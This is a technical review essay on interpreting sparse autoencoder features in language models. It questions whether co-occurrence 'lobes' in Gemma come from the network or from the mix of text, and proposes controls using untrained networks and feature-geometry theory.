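The random directions in this test spread evenly through the space, whereas Li and colleagues found that the real ones vary much more along some axes than others. One could instead draw random directions with the same spread as the model's activations, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) does for a different purpose. This would probably make little difference here, because with two lobes, any directions assigned without regard to the lobes should give a balanced accuracy of about 50% on features left out of training.

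With a dictionary this large, even a very weak match would pass both tests. Suppose two partitions each split the dictionary in half and agreed on 52% of features, where chance would give 50%. Their agreement would be about 18 standard deviations above that of shuffled labels. The regression had about 3,300 features for testing, so 55% accuracy on two equal lobes would be nearly six standard deviations better than guessing.

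The 74 standard deviations reported for the regression are harder to interpret, because by the same arithmetic even a perfect classifier would be only about 57 standard deviations above guessing. The random runs must therefore have varied less than coin flips would. This could happen if the lobes were unequal in size and the regression mostly guessed the larger one, or if there were too few random runs to measure the spread well.

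The shuffling test also treats every feature as independent evidence, but feature splitting can fill a dictionary with near-copies that have similar directions and fire in similar contexts. If the 16,000 features were equivalent to only 1,000 independent ones, the reported 954 standard deviations would fall to about 58, which is still far too large to be explained by chance.

### What the tests leave open

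Neither test addresses how separate the lobes are or how many there should be. Li and colleagues chose the number of lobes themselves and don't report a modularity score $Q$ for any partition. They would also need to compare $Q$ with its value on a null graph, because searching many partitions can produce a positive $Q$ even in a graph with no real groups.

To build a suitable null graph, the researchers could shuffle the table of which features fire in which blocks, keeping fixed the number of blocks each feature fires in and the number of features that fire in each block. They could then recalculate phi and repeat the clustering. Keeping the block totals matters because some text activates many more features than other text. A page of varied prose probably activates more than a list of near-identical lines, and this difference alone would make features co-occur more often than chance predicts.

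A higher $Q$ than that null graph's would show that the groups are real, but not that the network produces them. We can extend the earlier example by adding an equal number of features with the opposite pattern, firing in 1% of code blocks and 30% of all others. If we replace negative phi values with zero, no edge connects the two kinds of feature. With many features of each kind, the two-group division has a $Q$ of about 0.27, even though no feature affects any other.

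*Anatomy of Post-Training* used Leiden, an algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself, and found 814 clusters, but these still depend on which features fire in the same text. It scored pairs of features by normalised mutual information, which rises when two features fire together either more or less often than chance would predict. Two features that each fire in half of all samples but never together would get the maximum score of 1, so features that tend not to fire together could end up in the same cluster.

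The names of the lobes provide little independent support either, because they come from the same collection of text as the lobes. A group of features that fire in the same documents will favour certain kinds of document, and the names identify those kinds. We would expect some such pattern whether the lobes came from the network or from the text.

### The reply from geometry

Document types explain why two code features fire in the same blocks, but they don't directly explain why the features have similar decoder directions, which the SAE learned without any co-occurrence counts. In the invented example, phi would still be 0.20 if the network represented the two code features at right angles. A feature's direction predicts its lobe about four times in five, so this result is evidence about how the model represents text.

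A defender of lobes could also question the contrast between network and text. A language model learns from text, and representing the type of document helps it predict the next token. For example, an opening bracket is likely to be followed by different tokens in a Python program than in a chat log. If the model learns to track this difference, the pattern in the text is also part of the network.

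This is a good reply to the objection that the lobes are only an artefact of counting. It supports the claim that activity at layer 12 differs systematically between code and prose, which is much weaker than the claim that the model processes them in separate parts. A single network-wide signal that the text is code, used by every later component, would be enough to produce the difference.

A feature's direction and its firing are also less independent than the reply implies. An SAE learns to activate a feature when adding its decoder direction improves the reconstruction. If the model's activity on code has a large shared component, features whose directions partly align with that component will tend to fire on code. This could happen with almost any large set of directions, including random ones, so lobes might match directions even if the SAE has learned nothing about how individual features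 are arranged.

### SAEs with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs that could test this possibility, using layer 12 of the same Gemma model. In their *frozen decoder* SAEs, each of about 74,000 features gets a random direction that never changes, while the rest of the SAE trains normally. In a less strict version, the directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

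Random directions made the reconstruction worse. With an average of 160 active features per token, one type of SAE normally explained 85% of the variance in the model's activity, compared with 58% with a frozen decoder and 79% with the softer version.

The features were still surprisingly selective. Korznikov and colleagues tested how well the best single feature could identify properties such as a text's language, its programming language or the topic of a news story. At 225 active features per token, the frozen-decoder and fully trained versions of another type of SAE both averaged 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest that in a dictionary of this size some features will match a given concept by chance. In another test, GPT-4o mini used written descriptions of features to predict which passages would activate them, and was right 88% of the time for the softer version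 and 90% for the normal one.

A feature can therefore respond selectively to a kind of text even when its direction wasn't learned. Korznikov and colleagues didn't group their features by co-occurrence, but someone could build lobes from a frozen-decoder SAE and repeat the regression. If direction predicted lobe about as well as before, the match would follow from the overall layout of the model's activity. If accuracy fell to near 50%, the match would depend on the arrangement the SAE learned. Either result would show something about Gemma's activity on this text, but not how much of that activity's structure comes from training the language model.

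### SAEs on untrained networks

Measuring the effect of training requires an untrained network for comparison. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they did the same but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token at the input. A third version used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

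A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well each description identified the tokens that activated its feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, randomised networks scored lower than trained ones.

Features from randomised networks mostly fired on one token or a few, whereas features in the later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent something more abstract. Heap and colleagues stress that their result is a criticism of the scores and doesn't show that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from randomised ones.

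Heap and colleagues suggest that randomised networks may pass on structure already in the text. Suppose an input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$ plus noise, where only a few entries of $z$ are active. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$ plus transformed noise, so the same features are active and only their directions change. Random networks with nonlinear layers may also make activity sparser, and they leave open which effect is more important.

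In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the finding, one commenter accepted the result but attributed part of it to the automatic procedure for describing features. This is plausible because many of the features respond to a single token, which makes them very easy to describe. The commenter was also not surprised that SAEs would learn features of the data rather than of the model.

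Single-token features would be enough to produce a code lobe. A feature for the word "import" and one for a curly bracket will often fire in the same blocks, whether or not the network has been trained. Even without a network, we could treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature, record the blocks it appears in, and cluster the tokens by phi, and a group for code would almost certainly appear. The existence of a code lobe is therefore very weak evidence about what the model has learned, and conclusions about that depend mostly on the geometry.

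The geometry of an untrained network is harder to predict. With random embeddings, "import" and a curly bracket start with unrelated directions. Attention could then create some similarity, because it mixes information from earlier tokens into each position and code often repeats the same few symbols. Heap and colleagues compared individual features, not groups of features, so their results don't show how much of the match between lobes and directions would remain without training.

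### Grouping by words, graphs or directions

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* indirectly compares groupings based on text with groupings based on direction. It gives each GPT-2 feature its own graph, which connects tokens that appear together near the feature's strong activations. These graphs differ from the ones used to find lobes.

The researchers sorted the features into ten clusters by the similarity of these graphs. They did the same with two simpler methods, one based on how often each token appears in a feature's contexts and the other on decoder directions. They then labelled each feature by whether its typical tokens consist mainly of symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. *Purity* is the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster. *Alphabetic purity* is the average purity of clusters in which letters are the most common label, or zero if there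 are none.

| Basis of the clusters | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity |
|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies | 0.854 | 0.749 |
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0.000 |

The clusters based on decoder directions scored 0.754 for overall purity, which is apparently no better than putting every feature in a single group. Their alphabetic purity was zero, so letters were not the most common label in any cluster. If symbols were the most common label in all ten, overall purity would equal the share of features labelled as symbolic, however the features were sorted. This is probably what happened, because the researchers got the same two scores when they deleted all the edges from the token graphs.

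However, the measure is crude. About three-quarters of the features are probably symbolic, so a cluster could have far more than its share of alphabetic features and still count as symbolic. Token frequencies also have an advantage because the labels come from the same lists of tokens. Finally, the type of characters in a token is not the same as the type of document.

The agreement between the clusterings is more relevant. In this SAE, clusters from token frequencies and clusters from token graphs of the features' contexts had an adjusted Rand index of 0.208. Clusters from decoder directions and token graphs scored 0.002, almost exactly what chance would give. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear match between directions and lobes.

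The two findings don't contradict each other. The token graphs record how strongly tokens are connected but not which tokens they are, so a feature for French and one for English could have very similar graphs. Lobes group features that occur in the same documents, which would usually separate those two. The GPT-2 result is a reason not to assume that directions will match any grouping based on text, but it is weak evidence against lobes in particular.

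### Controls that would decide the matter

Most of the useful controls can be run with existing data and code. If lobes passed these controls, that would establish that they belong to the network's representation, but showing that the lobes are modules would still require interventions.

**Document type.** Researchers could use The Pile's source labels to measure co-occurrence separately within each source. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of blocks of type $t$, $p_{it}$ the share of those blocks in which feature $i$ fires, and $p_i$ the share of all blocks in which it fires. The covariance of two features, which is the part of phi that determines its sign, then divides into two sums:

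$$\text{cov}(i,j) = \sum_t \pi_t\,\text{cov}_t(i,j) + \sum_t \pi_t\,(p_{it}-p_i)(p_{jt}-p_j).$$

The first sum is co-occurrence within document types, and the second is co-occurrence that comes from differences between them. In the code example, the first sum is zero. If lobes built from the first sum alone resembled the originals and still matched decoder directions, differences between document types couldn't explain the lobes.

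Text of one type can still contain further types. A source of code may include Python and C, and a collection of papers may include physics and biology. Comparing blocks from the same long document would be stricter. Deng and colleagues go further by correlating activations across the tokens of one short prompt, which removes differences between documents but can't reveal groups as broad as lobes.

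Phi tends to be higher for pairs of features that fire at similar frequencies, and a feature's direction may also be related to its frequency. When Li and colleagues ranked the features of another SAE for the same layer by frequency, directions in the last third of the ranking aligned more closely with the main axes of variation in the model's activity. Frequency could therefore account for some of the match between lobes and directions. Researchers could test how much by shuffling labels only among features that fire about equally often. Deng and colleagues drop features active on more than 1% of tokens, but the remaining features still differ widely in frequency.

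Researchers could fit a topic model to the words in the same blocks, use each block's topic mixture to predict which features fire, and look for lobes in the co-occurrence that the topics fail to predict. The topics might not explain all of the co-occurrence. Jiang and colleagues used a topic model as a baseline in their search for correlated concepts and had a language model check the results against the text. The pairs they found with SAE features generally did better in this check than those from the topic model.

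**An untrained network.** Researchers could use the randomised models of Heap and colleagues to build lobes from a fully random network, a random network with trained embeddings, and a trained network, then measure how well a feature's direction predicts its lobe in each. The difference between the first two results would estimate the contribution of the trained embeddings, and the difference between the last two would estimate the contribution of what the other layers learned. This is probably the most informative of the five controls, because the text stays the same and only the network changes.

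The opposite comparison keeps the network and SAE the same and changes the text. If the same features stayed together when code made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the blocks, and when the prose came from different sources, the lobes would depend less on The Pile's particular mix of text. The near-identical clusters that *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* recovered from Python alone can't show this, because they came from each feature's own contexts and not from features firing together. The new text should still contain some code, because phi would have too little data to group code features that hardly ever fire.

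## Why co-occurring features point in similar directions

Even if lobes passed all of these controls, we would still need to explain why features that fire in the same documents have similar decoder directions. Li and colleagues say they have not explained this. Other researchers have proposed explanations, but mostly for small groups of features, such as those for the months of the year. These explanations may not apply to lobes, which contain thousands of features that may share nothing except the kind of document they appear in.

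### How much similarity a lobe needs

The regression identified a feature's lobe from its direction about 80% of the time, which requires little similarity between features in the same lobe. Suppose that each code feature's direction, scaled to length 1, has a component of 0.0175 along one shared axis, that each non-code feature's direction has a component of −0.0175, and that the directions are otherwise random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.021 along any given axis, so an ideal classifier would be right 80% of the time. The average cosine similarity between two features in the same lobe would be only 0.0003. A real regression would need a slightly larger component because it has to estimate the axis from a limited number of features.

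The same accuracy could also arise without any shared axis. Suppose the dictionary consisted of 1,000 clumps of nearly parallel features, each clump pointing in a random direction and lying entirely within one lobe. A linear classifier with 2,304 weights can fit any labelling of 1,000 independent directions, so after training on some members of each clump, it could label the others correctly even if the lobes had no geometric structure beyond the clumps.

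Researchers could distinguish these cases by putting all the features of each clump in either the training data or the test data. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the lobes would have some large-scale geometry. If it fell to about 50%, the match would come from small groups. Li and colleagues' finding that features with similar directions have higher phi coefficients is compatible with both cases.

### Correlated features in too few dimensions

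The oldest explanation is that networks can store correlated features more efficiently when they are close together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Features that are independent and equally important spread out, like electric charges on a sphere. Features that tend not to fire together often share a small subspace at right angles to the rest, where interference between them adds little error.

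Correlated features sometimes merged into one, much as principal component analysis keeps the sum of two features that rise and fall together and discards their difference. Merging alone would not produce a lobe, because it replaces two features with one, and a lobe has thousands of distinct features. The paper did not claim to have a comprehensive theory of how correlated features arrange themselves.

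Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used correlations from real text. They listed which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia, then trained a network to compress the list into $m$ numbers and rebuild it. The network reconstructs word $i$ as

$$\hat f_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big).$$

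Here $f_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $w_i$ is its direction, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference from other words. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, interference from "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". In the usual account of superposition, by contrast, interference is noise that the network must remove.

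The network relied heavily on context. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it at only 0.2 instead of 1. It could barely recover words related to the Beatles when they appeared alone, but recovered them fairly well in context. For both "Christmas" and "Beatles", context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained the word.

Sharing directions also allows smaller weights. Storing 10,000 words separately, with the ReLU removing the interference, takes directions whose squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the network keeps only the 200 most important patterns of co-occurrence, the squared lengths add up to 200. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, therefore favours sharing. Words formed clear clusters by meaning when $m$ was 200 and weaker ones when it was 800. Clear clusters reappeared at 800 when Prieto and colleagues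 added weight decay.

The arrangement of features also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a smaller experiment, 12 artificial features had correlations like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each its own dimension. We do not know how many underlying features Gemma has to fit into 2,304 dimensions, so we cannot say which of these cases it resembles.

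Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the geometry from the text itself. They start with word embeddings, vectors that simple models learn from counts of which words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, these models approximate the table

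$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

A word pair's entry is positive if the two words co-occur more often than chance. With enough dimensions, the dot product of the two words' vectors roughly equals that entry, so words that co-occur get similar directions. Karkada and colleagues proved that this arranges the months in a circle and historical years along an open curve, and they found similar shapes inside large language models.

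They then deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The circle remains because the months also co-occur with many other words that depend on the season, such as "ski" and "beach". The effect of a shared variable, such as the season, grows with the number of words it influences.

This makes document type a plausible cause of lobes. Suppose half of a collection of text is code, and there are 16,000 features. Half of the features are 50% more frequent than average in code and 50% less frequent in the other text, and the rest have the opposite pattern. The largest eigenvalue of $M$ would be about 4,000, while deleting all the co-occurrences among any 12 features would change the table by only about 3 on the same scale.

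Li and colleagues found only weak agreement between the lobes and clusters of decoder directions. If document type dominated the geometry, as this simple version implies, clustering the directions would recover the lobes almost perfectly, so other variables must account for most of the geometry. An SAE could also use a few features to represent that the text is code, which would leave little of that signal in the others.

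Neither study tested lobes directly. Wikipedia contains little code, and the clusters that Prieto and colleagues describe, such as sports or verbs, are much narrower than a lobe. Their study did find a science cluster with separate regions for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, so co-occurrence can organise directions at more than one scale.

This explanation doesn't imply computational modularity. Prieto and colleagues' main network only reconstructs a list of words, and a word embedding model has no later layers in which modules could do separate work, yet both give related words similar directions. In Prieto and colleagues' network, even poorly reconstructed words clustered by meaning, so a feature's position can indicate its subject when the network represents little else about it.

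### Features placed by meaning or use

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel argues that feature directions carry information that is not captured by when each feature fires or how the features correlate. He imagines replacing a model's activity with a substitute in which the same features fire on the same inputs, but their directions are chosen almost at random. He claims that this substitute would be less useful to the model.

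His clearest example is that the days of the week lie on a circle in order. We can't tell from a list of seven separate features that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. He also cites feature splitting and two-dimensional maps of features as evidence that a feature's position depends on its meaning. The maps would look random if positions carried no further information.

The circle is weaker evidence for Mendel's claim now than in 2024. Karkada and colleagues can derive ordered circles from co-occurrence, and Prieto and colleagues found a circle for the days of the week in a network that only reconstructed lists of words. Mendel acknowledged that a more careful account of superposition might include correlations, but he thought important structure would remain unexplained. The later work suggests that correlations explain more of that structure than he expected.

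Co-occurrence may have created the circle formed by the days of the week, but the model's later layers respond to where the activity lies on it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* moved Llama-3.1-8B's activity gradually from the average position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday", and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

Geometry can also arise because it helps a network do its task, even when the inputs have no correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on pairs of US cities to name the compass direction from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any other two. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because it could solve the task by subtracting coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the part of each city's representation that held its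 coordinates, and to 22% when they removed that part.

For lobes, the equivalent would be an axis that later layers use as a measure of how much the text resembles code. Features that normally fire on code could have a small positive component along it, which would be enough for the regression. Moving activity along this axis should then change the model's predictions in a way that moving it along an equally variable axis unrelated to document type does not.

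Like any network-wide signal, such an axis would not by itself divide the model into modules. Similar directions could help a later component respond to one lobe and not the others, because a component that reads a small subspace picks up every feature in it. But a lobe with more than 5,000 features has enough directions to span all 2,304 dimensions, so no component could select a lobe just by reading a part of the space that the other lobes don't use.

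Mendel's essay also gives a reason for caution about clusters. He imagines a space in which every sentence on the internet sits near others with similar meanings. The sentences would form clusters, but only because the internet contains many similar sentences, not because clusters organise the space. Lobes could likewise be a by-product of some other structure in the model's activity.

### One feature split among many directions

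An SAE may also represent a single underlying feature with many similar directions. This can happen when the underlying feature needs more than one dimension, such as months arranged in a circle, because each SAE feature has only one direction.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) argue in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual penalty on the sum of activations encourages an SAE to learn features that point in similar directions. Suppose an SAE has two perpendicular directions that span the plane of a circle of radius 1. A point on the circle halfway between them needs an activation of about 0.71 on each, so the penalised sum is about 1.41. Adding a third direction through the point would reduce the sum to 1, even though the first two could already reconstruct the point exactly.

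Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version for a feature with two or more dimensions. Adding almost any new direction within the feature's subspace lowers the average loss if the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere, the SAE uses the best possible activations and the penalty is not too strong. The proof does not cover other sparsity penalties, such as the count of active features in Li and colleagues' loss. The same incentive probably exists there, since that count also falls in the example, from two to one.

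Splitting becomes unavoidable when the SAE can use only a few features at a time. For a feature with $d$ dimensions, an SAE that describes it with at most $k<d$ active directions needs at least

$$N \geq C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

directions, where $t$ is the size of the feature's activity, $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable error, and $C$ depends on $d$, $k$ and the range of values the feature takes. To follow a whole circle to within 10% of its radius with one active SAE feature at a time would take 32 directions. Neighbouring directions would be about 11 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

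Real dictionaries show some redundancy. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 features that respond to the names of months in an existing SAE for Mistral-7B. They also looked for clusters of more than three similar decoder directions and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 1.67 features per dimension in Mistral-7B and 2.18 in GPT-2. This is far less redundancy than in a dictionary of 16,000 features in 1,000 tight clumps, so splitting could explain some of the regression's accuracy but probably not all of it.

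Features that share one underlying feature need not all be parallel. On a circle, neighbouring directions are similar, but opposite ones point away from each other. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* studies this for *manifolds* in general, which are curved shapes such as circles and surfaces. In SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, many features each covered part of a manifold, with considerable overlap. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the decade and others tracked the last digit, so they fired on every tenth year.

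The study tested which measures could recover the groups, using three features each for colours, days and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed. The share of one feature's appearances in which another also fired worked well, as did a measure based on the Ising model from physics:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

Each $s_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and −1 otherwise. The term $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ estimates how strongly features $i$ and $j$ depend on each other, controlling for the other features. A strong negative coupling can also indicate a shared manifold, since features that cover different parts of it rarely fire together.

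A test on nine features is small, but the measure relies on a distinction that is useful for studying lobes. Two features may co-occur because they describe parts of the same thing, or because two separate things appear in the same documents. Phi doesn't distinguish these cases. Couplings could remove much of the second kind of co-occurrence if other features in the dictionary indicate the document type. Rebuilding the lobes from couplings would show how much of them remains.

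Feature splitting is a poor explanation for a whole lobe, because features for brackets, variable names and algebra are not pieces of one low-dimensional shape. Splitting does predict small clumps inside lobes, since features for different months often fire in the same block. It also predicts that lobes will match directions less closely if the SAE stops splitting features.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE that could be used to check this. It replaces single directions with small groups of directions, six each in GPT-2, and limits how many groups are active. One group identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. Its reconstruction was slightly worse. Researchers could cluster these groups into lobes and test whether a group's subspace still predicted its lobe.

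Splitting does not imply computational modularity either, since the pieces of one feature are not separate working parts. The groups may still correspond to something the model uses. In Mistral-7B, removing the month group's subspace lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41% on prompts that called for one, whereas removing the weekday subspace lowered it only to 85%. This is good evidence that the model partly separates months from weekdays, but not that it separates code from prose.

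### Directions that the SAE mixes together

The similarity could also arise because the SAE has too few features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines an SAE with one feature and an input with two correlated underlying features. Training tilts the SAE's single direction towards the second underlying feature because this reduces the reconstruction error, and the SAE then reconstructs both features imperfectly. If the two underlying features tend not to appear together, the direction tilts away from the second one.

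On a larger scale, this could produce the pattern required for lobes. Suppose Gemma's activity contains a general code signal that the SAE's 16,000 features do not fully capture. Features that fire on code would tilt towards this signal and features that fire on prose away from it. A component of about 0.02 would be enough to explain the regression, even if the model stored the underlying features at right angles.

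*Feature Hedging* did not show this for thousands of features, but the idea can be tested. A wider SAE should capture more of the missing signal and mix its features less, so the match between lobes and directions should weaken as width increases. A wider SAE could also split features more, which could strengthen the match, so researchers would also need to keep features from the same clump together in the regression. If hedging were responsible for the match, it would reflect a limitation of the SAE and would not support computational modularity.

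### SAEs that expect features to form blocks

Yuxiao Li, first author of the lobe study, later wrote a series of posts on feature geometry with other collaborators. They aimed to find groups of related features and then train SAEs on the assumption that such groups exist, rather than that features are independent.

Li, Baker, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Structure*, looked for square blocks of high values along the diagonal of a table of cosine similarities. These blocks should appear if related features point in similar directions and are listed next to each other. They used artificial embeddings of five family relations (parent, sibling, spouse, uncle and grandparent). The average similarity was about 0.72 within a category and 0.18 between categories. They could also predict the embedding for "uncle" fairly well from those for "parent" and "sibling".

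Five relations give only ten pairs, and the embeddings did not come from a language model. This experiment therefore cannot establish block structure as a property of language models, which is how the post presents it.

Li, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Method*, describe how to build such structure into training. They replace the usual sparsity penalty with a penalty for departing from a *prior*, a probability distribution that states in advance how features should behave. The prior is

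$$p(z)=\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_p),$$

where $z$ lists the feature activations and $\Sigma_p$ says how strongly each pair should vary together. A block-shaped $\Sigma_p$ would tell the SAE to expect groups of features that fire together.

*Basic Method* compares this variational method with an ordinary SAE on artificial data. When three features had correlations of 0.8, the variational method had a reconstruction error of 0.018, compared with 0.025 for the ordinary SAE. But it used 14 of 32 units and the ordinary SAE used 10, so some of the improvement may come from using more units. The paper also says that a prior with correlations recovers features better than one without them, but its tables do not compare the two priors, and they report reconstruction error rather than recovery of the original features.

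*Basic Structure* left tests of structured priors on language models to later posts in the series. Even if an SAE trained with such a prior succeeded, any co-occurring groups that the prior had encouraged would not be independent evidence for lobes. A match between the groups and decoder directions would be more informative, because this prior applies only to activations, but it would not show whether the groups have separate functions in the model.

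## Whether a feature basis avoids the problem of polysemantic neurons

Lobes, like most of the alternative groupings, are made of SAE features. Researchers switched from neurons to features because a polysemantic neuron links modules that are otherwise unrelated, which is why the small rotated network had a $Q$ of 0 despite its two separate tracks. Whether features avoid this problem depends on how often they also link unrelated modules.

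### Why features need not be perfect

Suppose a layer serves two modules of equal size. Most of its nodes connect to one module only, but a share $m$ of them are mixed and divide their edges equally between the two. If we put half of the mixed nodes in each group, half of their edge weight crosses the boundary, so a share $1 - m/2$ of all edge weight stays inside a group. Chance would put half of it there, which leaves

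$$Q = \left(1-\frac{m}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-m}{2}.$$

$Q$ is 0 if every node is mixed, as in the rotated network, but 0.45 if only one node in ten is mixed, which is close to the maximum of 0.5. A graph of features could therefore show nearly all of the modularity that isn't visible in a graph of neurons, even if a tenth of the features are mixed.

Most features seem to have a meaning that someone can describe. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* had a language model describe the features of an SAE for Pythia-160M, then tested each description on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.8. These scores are far from perfect, but we would expect them if most features respond to one kind of thing.

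A mixed feature also does little harm if everything it mixes belongs to the same lobe. The objections to features are therefore serious for lobes mainly when a feature mixes things from different lobes.

### Larger SAEs add features that smaller ones lack

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE features are *canonical* units, meaning that they are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. To test completeness, they used *stitching*, in which they added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one for the same layer and checked whether the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved. An improvement meant that the feature carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while a worse reconstruction meant that the combined SAE was now representing the same thing twice.

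They applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two Gemma Scope SAEs. Between the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, a feature from the larger one usually helped if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7. About 43% of the larger SAE's features (657 of 1,536) were new in this sense. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest features in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3.

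A graph of the smaller dictionary has no node for "make sure". A missing node is a fairly mild problem for lobes, because it makes a group less complete but doesn't join it to another group. It would be worse if a small SAE had no features for some module, because the graph wouldn't show the gap.

### Features that combine simpler ones

To test whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activity. The meta-SAE had 2,304 directions and used an average of four to rebuild each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

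The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so those pieces probably don't fully account for the Einstein feature. But the pieces closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE. Some features in larger SAEs therefore seem to represent combinations of things that smaller SAEs represent separately.

The sparsity penalty encourages such *composed features*, like Clarke and colleagues' "red circle". Suppose objects come in three colours and three shapes. An SAE can describe them with six simple features or with nine composed ones, such as "blue square". The nine add no information, but each object activates only one of them, instead of two simple features, so training favours them whenever the SAE has enough features.

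The "blue square" feature would be easy to interpret, but it can connect modules just as a polysemantic neuron does. Suppose the later layers handle colour and shape separately, with one output for each of the six properties. If we use the six simple features, each has a single edge, and separating the colours from the shapes gives a $Q$ of 0.5. If we use the nine composed features instead, each has one edge to a colour output and one to a shape output. Half of the edge weight then crosses between the groups wherever we put the composed features, so separating colours from shapes gives a $Q$ of at most 0.

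This objection probably matters little for the three lobes. Features for "blue", "square" and "blue square" would all tend to fire in ordinary prose, and so would most of the pieces of an Einstein feature. The objection matters much more for groups of a few dozen features, where Einstein could reasonably belong with physicists, Germans or celebrities. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several widths and pick the one that suits the task, which is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool. But anyone claiming that a particular group exists in the network needs to show that it appears at more than one width.

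### Other random seeds give other features

Researchers choose an SAE's width for a reason, but its random seed is arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, changing only their random initial weights. It then paired their features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. Two features counted as shared if both methods paired them with a similarity of at least 0.7.

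Only 42% of the features were shared between two SAEs trained with different seeds. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds instead of two, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these unmatched features had good descriptions, so they were not just noise.

The overlap was lower in wider SAEs and in those with more active features per token, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on the sum of the activations were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) also found less overlap in wider SAEs. In SAEs with 512 features, 91.8% of the features had a match under another seed, compared with 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768.

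Li and colleagues used an SAE with about 16,000 features, which is wide enough for the random seed to affect which features it learns. The public SAEs can't show how large this effect is because, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Comparing lobes across that collection could therefore make them look more stable than they are.

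This objection has a good reply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across seeds account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. Unstable features mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording, and each has little effect. In a synthetic model, SAEs with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different features. For example, if a model represents the months in a circle, one SAE could learn a feature centred on March and another a feature centred halfway between March and April.

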